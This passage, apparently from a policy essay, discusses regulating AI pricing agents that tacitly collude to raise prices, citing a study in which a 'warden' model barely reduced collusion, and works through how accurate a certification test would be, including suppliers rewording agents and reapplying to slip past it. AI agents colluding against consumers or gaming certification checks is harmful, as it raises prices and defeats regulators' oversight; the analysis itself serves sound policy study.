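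One objection to holding software to a stricter standard is that people may lawfully do what the agents do. A petrol station owner, for example, can watch the station across the road and match its prices. Riemer and his co-authors reply that the law tolerates this among people because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that it is not hard for AI agents to sustain. An examiner could check this claim by having people set prices in the same simulated market as the agents. If people colluded as successfully as the agents, the case for a special rule would be much weaker.

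Others think that existing law can adapt. California, for instance, has passed a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion but have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. One objection is that high prices in a real market can have innocent causes, such as high costs or few sellers, so a court that looked only at prices might punish the wrong firms. A simulated test has an advantage because the examiner sets the costs and knows the competitive price.

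A third group expects technical fixes or competition between AI suppliers to solve the problem. Suppliers have little reason to solve it, since their clients earn more when prices are high. The evidence on technical fixes is mixed. When Riemer and his co-authors added another copy of the small model as a "warden" that could fine the sellers, the index was 0.393, compared with 0.442 without the warden, a difference well within the margin of error. But a one-sentence instruction kept GPT-5.4 at the competitive price. That result is a good reason to test agents, since a test could tell the two models apart, and to doubt the presumption that every reasoning agent will collude until its owner proves otherwise.

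### What a pass or a fail is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pricing agents are harmful, and that the test correctly classifies 80% of both the harmful and the harmless agents. It flags 80 of the harmful agents and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 80 of the 260 flagged agents, or about 31%, are harmful.

A pass is more informative. The test passes 740 agents, of which 20 are harmful, so a pass lowers the chance that an agent is harmful from 10% to 2.7%. Both figures depend on how common harmful agents are to begin with:

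| Harmful agents among all agents | Harmful agents among those flagged | Harmful agents among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

If Riemer and his co-authors are right that these agents usually collude, the bottom row is the closest to reality. Most agents that fail certification would then be harmful, but so would one in five that pass. If harmful agents are rare, passing means little because almost every agent was harmless anyway, and most of the agents banned for failing would be harmless.

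An authority could treat a flag as a reason for a closer look, as merger authorities do with upward pricing pressure. Suppose it gives the 260 flagged agents a second test that is also right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. That test would flag 64 of the harmful agents and 36 of the harmless ones, so 64% of the agents that failed twice would be harmful. But 36 of the original 100 harmful agents would now get through. The improvement would be smaller if both tests used the same simulated market, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A joint trial with real rivals would be a better second test, and the authority would need to run it for only about a quarter of the agents.

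Repeated attempts would weaken the certificate. If a harmful agent has a 20% chance of passing each time, and its supplier can change a few words and reapply, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The authority would have to record every attempt and ask for stronger evidence after each failure.
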